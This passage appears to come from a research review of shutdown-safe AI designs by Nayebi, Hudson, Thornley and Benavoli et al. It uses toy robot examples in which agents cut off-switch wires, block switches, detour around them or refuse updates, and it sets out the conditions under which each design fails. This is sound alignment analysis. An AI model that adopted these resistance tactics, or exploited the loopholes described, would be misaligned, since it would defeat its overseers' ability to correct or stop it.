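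The objection about learning does not apply to this design, because the robot gets the same score for waiting however much it knows about what its owner wants. The design also works despite any error in the task score that stays within the limit, which designers can enforce by cutting off extreme values. It still works in the partially observable game, and Nayebi's agent can send messages to share what it knows before the person decides.

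The deference score itself now has to be right. Nayebi also considers agents that have learned their scores imperfectly, and proves that the probability of a failure is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{\Delta_1}+\frac{1}{\Delta_2}+\frac{1}{\Delta_3}\right)\left(\varepsilon_{\text{planning}} + 4\,\varepsilon_{\text{model}}\right),$$

where the $\Delta$s measure how far the weights exceed their minimum values, and the two $\varepsilon$s measure how far the agent's plans fall short of the best ones and how wrong its learned utility can be. Raising the upper weights makes the $\Delta$s larger, which helps against errors in the task score. It doesn't help against errors in the deference score, because the weight on deference multiplies those too. If the learned deference score is wrong by 0.5 in even one possible situation, the formula gives a limit above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. In practice,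 Nayebi would write the five scores into the agent by hand, which makes the most important one short enough to check.

An agent that always defers will also defer to a toddler. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting the person, and vice versa. To guarantee that the person doesn't lose on average, Nayebi makes two assumptions: the person switches the agent off whenever that is the better option given what they know, and switching it off at once would do no harm on average. The toddler in the self-driving car violates the first assumption, and switching off a car on a motorway may violate the second. So the person's competence still affects whether deference is a good idea, even though it no longer affects whether the agent defers.

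The guarantee no longer holds if someone hacks the agent and changes its scores. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem: determining whether any given program will ever stop, which is impossible in general. But it is feasible to check the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

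### A goal with no reason to resist updates

Nayebi adds new objectives to the agent's task. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes any ordinary goal and changes how the agent receives reward for it. Hudson treats shutdown as a goal update in which the new goal is to stop.

The method has three parts. First, designers give the agent a reliable way to refuse updates without losing any value, so it has no reason to cut wires or hide evidence. Second, they reward each action immediately with its expected long-run value under the original goal, calculated as if the agent will refuse all updates. The agent receives this amount whether or not it refuses, and it maximizes only the current step's reward. Third, they add a small bonus $\delta$ for accepting updates.

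Suppose clearing the study is worth 10 to the robot, and it loses 1 if it first cuts the wire to the off switch. The owner is about to tell it to stop, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Robot's choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Starts clearing, refuses to stop | 10 | 10 |
| Starts clearing, agrees to stop | 0 | 10.1 |
| Cuts the wire, refuses to stop | 9 | 9 |
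| Cuts the wire, agrees to stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The original robot refuses to stop, but the transformed robot starts clearing and stops when told. It already has its reward by then, so it loses nothing by stopping. Until an order arrives, it does what the original robot would have done, so the transformation doesn't make it less useful. Hudson proves this for any goal that doesn't value preventing updates for its own sake, as long as the rest of the world doesn't react to which goal the agent has.

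Yudkowsky's argument about learning first does not apply to this robot. It may want to read its owner's letters, but keeping out of the owner's reach while it reads takes effort and gains it nothing. A wrong estimate of value doesn't change its choice either, because the same estimate appears in the rewards for accepting and refusing, so the reward for accepting is larger by $\delta$ whatever the error.

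The agent does need a correct belief about the refusal mechanism. If the robot thinks its owner could override a refusal 20% of the time, starting to clear the study while refusing is worth only 8 by its original goal. Cutting the wire first is still worth 9, so the transformed robot cuts the wire. Designers therefore have to build a veto that works and persuade the agent that it does, while hoping the agent never uses it. If training fails and the agent keeps its original goal, they will have given it an easy way to refuse correction.

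Hudson tested the method on two small grid worlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles that might each send a shutdown signal, only one of which was legitimate. The transformed agent usually disabled only the illegitimate signal, which agents trained in other ways almost never did. In the second, a legitimate signal told a fruit-picking agent to stop picking unripe fruit. The transformed agent again came closest to the intended behaviour, though a large reward for accepting updates also worked well.

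For agents that build other agents, Hudson extends the veto to every descendant, so an update needs the approval of the agent and all its predecessors. This assumes designers can list the actions that would create an agent without the property. Hudson also acknowledges that an agent might do permanent damage before anyone sends an update.

### No preference about when to stop

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) keeps the agent's goal but removes its preferences about how long it runs. The agent can prefer one week of operation to another, but has no preference between any week and any month. Thornley calls this "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST.

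Having no preference is different from valuing two things equally. If you valued mint and pistachio ice cream exactly equally, adding chocolate chips to the mint would make you prefer it. Many people would still be undecided, which means their preferences are incomplete. For a POST agent, no improvement to the month, however large, makes it preferable to the week. Thornley defines an agent as having no preference between two options if it chooses between them at random.

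Thornley argues that real choices only change the probabilities of an agent running for different lengths of time. Someone who doesn't mind which ice cream they get won't bribe the seller to make one flavour more likely, and Thornley expects competent agents to follow the same principle. The agent will then never give anything up to make a longer run more likely, which Thornley calls neutrality. It therefore wouldn't toss a coin to decide whether to resist shutdown, as one might expect.

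Here is one of Thornley's examples, with tidied rooms in place of paperclips. A robot may run for one or two days. If it leaves the switch alone, there is a 90% chance that its owner turns it off after the first day. Blocking the switch reduces that chance to 10% but takes as long as tidying one room.

| | Rooms tidied if it runs one day | Rooms tidied if it runs two days | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
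| Leaves the switch alone | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Blocks the switch | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises the average blocks the switch. A neutral robot compares the options separately for each length of run, and it leaves the switch alone because that is better for both lengths.

This works whatever the agent wants to do with its time, so a robot with Carey's sign error would also leave the switch alone in this example. Learning doesn't change the result, however valuable a month of reading letters may be, because the robot compares a month in which it evaded its owner with a month in which it didn't, and evasion only wastes effort. The design does require that training produces neutrality and that resisting always leaves the agent worse off.

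Thornley acknowledges exceptions to the second condition. A robot might build a factory on top of its off switch because that happens to be the best site, a problem Thornley thinks designers can deal with by providing several switches. A robot might also regard surviving an attempt at resistance as evidence that it is powerful and can achieve more. Thornley expects such a robot to devote very few resources to resisting, since succeeding with little effort would be even better evidence of power.

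To train neutrality, designers reduce an agent's reward when it repeats a run of the same length, and keep it from observing which lengths it chose before. Its best strategy is then to vary the length at random. *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, by Thornley and colleagues, reports that simple agents in grid worlds learned to do this while still pursuing their goals effectively within each length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied the method to larger networks and to four language models. In an unfamiliar setting where the language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred, they did so 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward. This is encouraging, but the theory requires an agent that never pays for such influence.

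Neutrality also makes an agent less useful. Thorstad describes a grid world with two coins, in which a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects both coins, while a neutral one varies the length at random and often misses a coin. Adding more coins to the longer run can make the loss as large as you like. Some loss is hard to avoid, since an agent that works to stay on to collect more coins has the same reason to block its off switch. But neutrality also rules out harmless ways of staying on. If a flat battery counts as the end of a run, a neutral robot won't spend a minute plugging itself in unless its designers make it value a charged battery for some other reason.

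Hudson raises a different problem. Very unlikely events can dominate a neutral agent's choices. Suppose a robot can either dust indoors or repair a wet roof, where it will almost certainly fall and break. If it is still running tomorrow, dusted shelves will be worth 1 and a repaired roof 10. A robot that ignores the effect of its choice on how long it runs will climb onto the roof.

### The case for keeping uncertainty

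Nayebi, Hudson and Thornley all make shutdown independent of the agent's uncertainty about values. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, argues that safe agents still need uncertainty, along with the other two properties in its title.

The argument for uncertainty is that, in a signalling game, an agent defers to people who make mistakes only if it is uncertain about what they value.

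The argument for incomplete preferences is that a perfectly rational person can appear to make mistakes. Suppose the owner rates a library 8 for work and 2 for guests, and a bedroom 3 for work and 7 for guests. If forced to choose, the owner weighs work against guests as best they can, and picks the library if work gets more than half the weight and the bedroom if work gets less. If the weight varies slightly around one half from day to day, the choice will vary too. An agent that assumes a single utility function will treat these choices as close to random, and if it has no uncertainty about the owner's values, it won't defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues point out that developers usually collect preference data for language models by making people pick one of two answers. They propose letting people reply that they can't compare the options, and giving the agent several utility functions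 instead of one. If the person is rational, the agent then has no option better than deferring.

The third requirement comes from their shutdown game, in which the agent's options include blocking a shutdown that the person has ordered and causing one that the person hasn't. Benavoli and colleagues want the value of obeying to be independent of the task. They prove that the agent's utility must then be the sum of a shutdown part and a task part, and that the shutdown part must depend on what the person has ordered. The simplest version adds a bonus $\gamma$ for obeying.

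No finite bonus for complying with shutdown is always enough. If each task is worth up to 10, a bonus of 25 outweighs two tasks, but an agent that could finish three by ignoring the order would gain 30. An infinite bonus fails too, because infinity plus 3 is no larger than infinity plus 2, so the agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, under which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. This utility is "non-Archimedean", meaning that no number of smaller gains can add up to the larger one. Nayebi's finite weights can give compliance the same priority in a single round because the task score has a limit.

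They also warn against learning the shutdown part from examples, and recommend building it in and learning only the part about tasks. If the data don't record whether people had ordered a shutdown, the agent learns only what they wanted most often. It will then try to prevent shutdown if they usually wanted the agent on, and to cause shutdown if they usually wanted it off.

In this design, the agent obeys a shutdown order because compliance comes first, so it would comply even if it were certain about every task. Uncertainty affects only the second layer, where it gives the agent a reason to consult the person about the task, and that reason still fades as the agent learns. On shutdown, Benavoli and colleagues therefore agree with Carey more than their title suggests.

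Strict priority has its own difficulties. They note that a robot with an absolute rule against killing might refuse to drive, since driving always carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think an order to shut down is clear enough to avoid most of this trouble, as long as the robot's surroundings allow it to stop safely. But a robot that gave absolute priority to hearing such orders might refuse to use a vacuum cleaner in case the noise drowned one out. They leave open how to implement a utility function with this priority, and they don't model time, so their agent can't prepare for an order that hasn't come yet.

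### The garden door again

Carey's last game is a useful test of these designs because the robot gains 0.01 by going round the switch. Hudson's robot takes this detour, through the garden. If it can refuse updates without losing any value, the hall is worth 28 and the garden 28.01, and the bonus for accepting updates is the same on both routes. Hudson's definition still counts the robot as corrigible, because it would choose the garden even if nobody could ever stop it. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage preventing updates when the robot loses nothing by it, so designers have to make sure the robot loses value if it disrupts the channel for updates.

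Thornley's robot also takes the detour, since the garden is slightly better for any given length of run. The shutdown game of Benavoli and colleagues doesn't rule out the detour, because the robot chooses its route before anyone orders it to stop.

Nayebi's robot has a reason to give up the 0.01, because its second score penalises any change in whether the switch works, and no task gain can outweigh that penalty. Of the four designs, only this one meets Carey's third requirement, that the agent have an incentive to keep its switch. But the robot works out the penalty from its own beliefs about the switch. If it doesn't know that the switch can't stop it in the garden, it sees no penalty and goes through the door.
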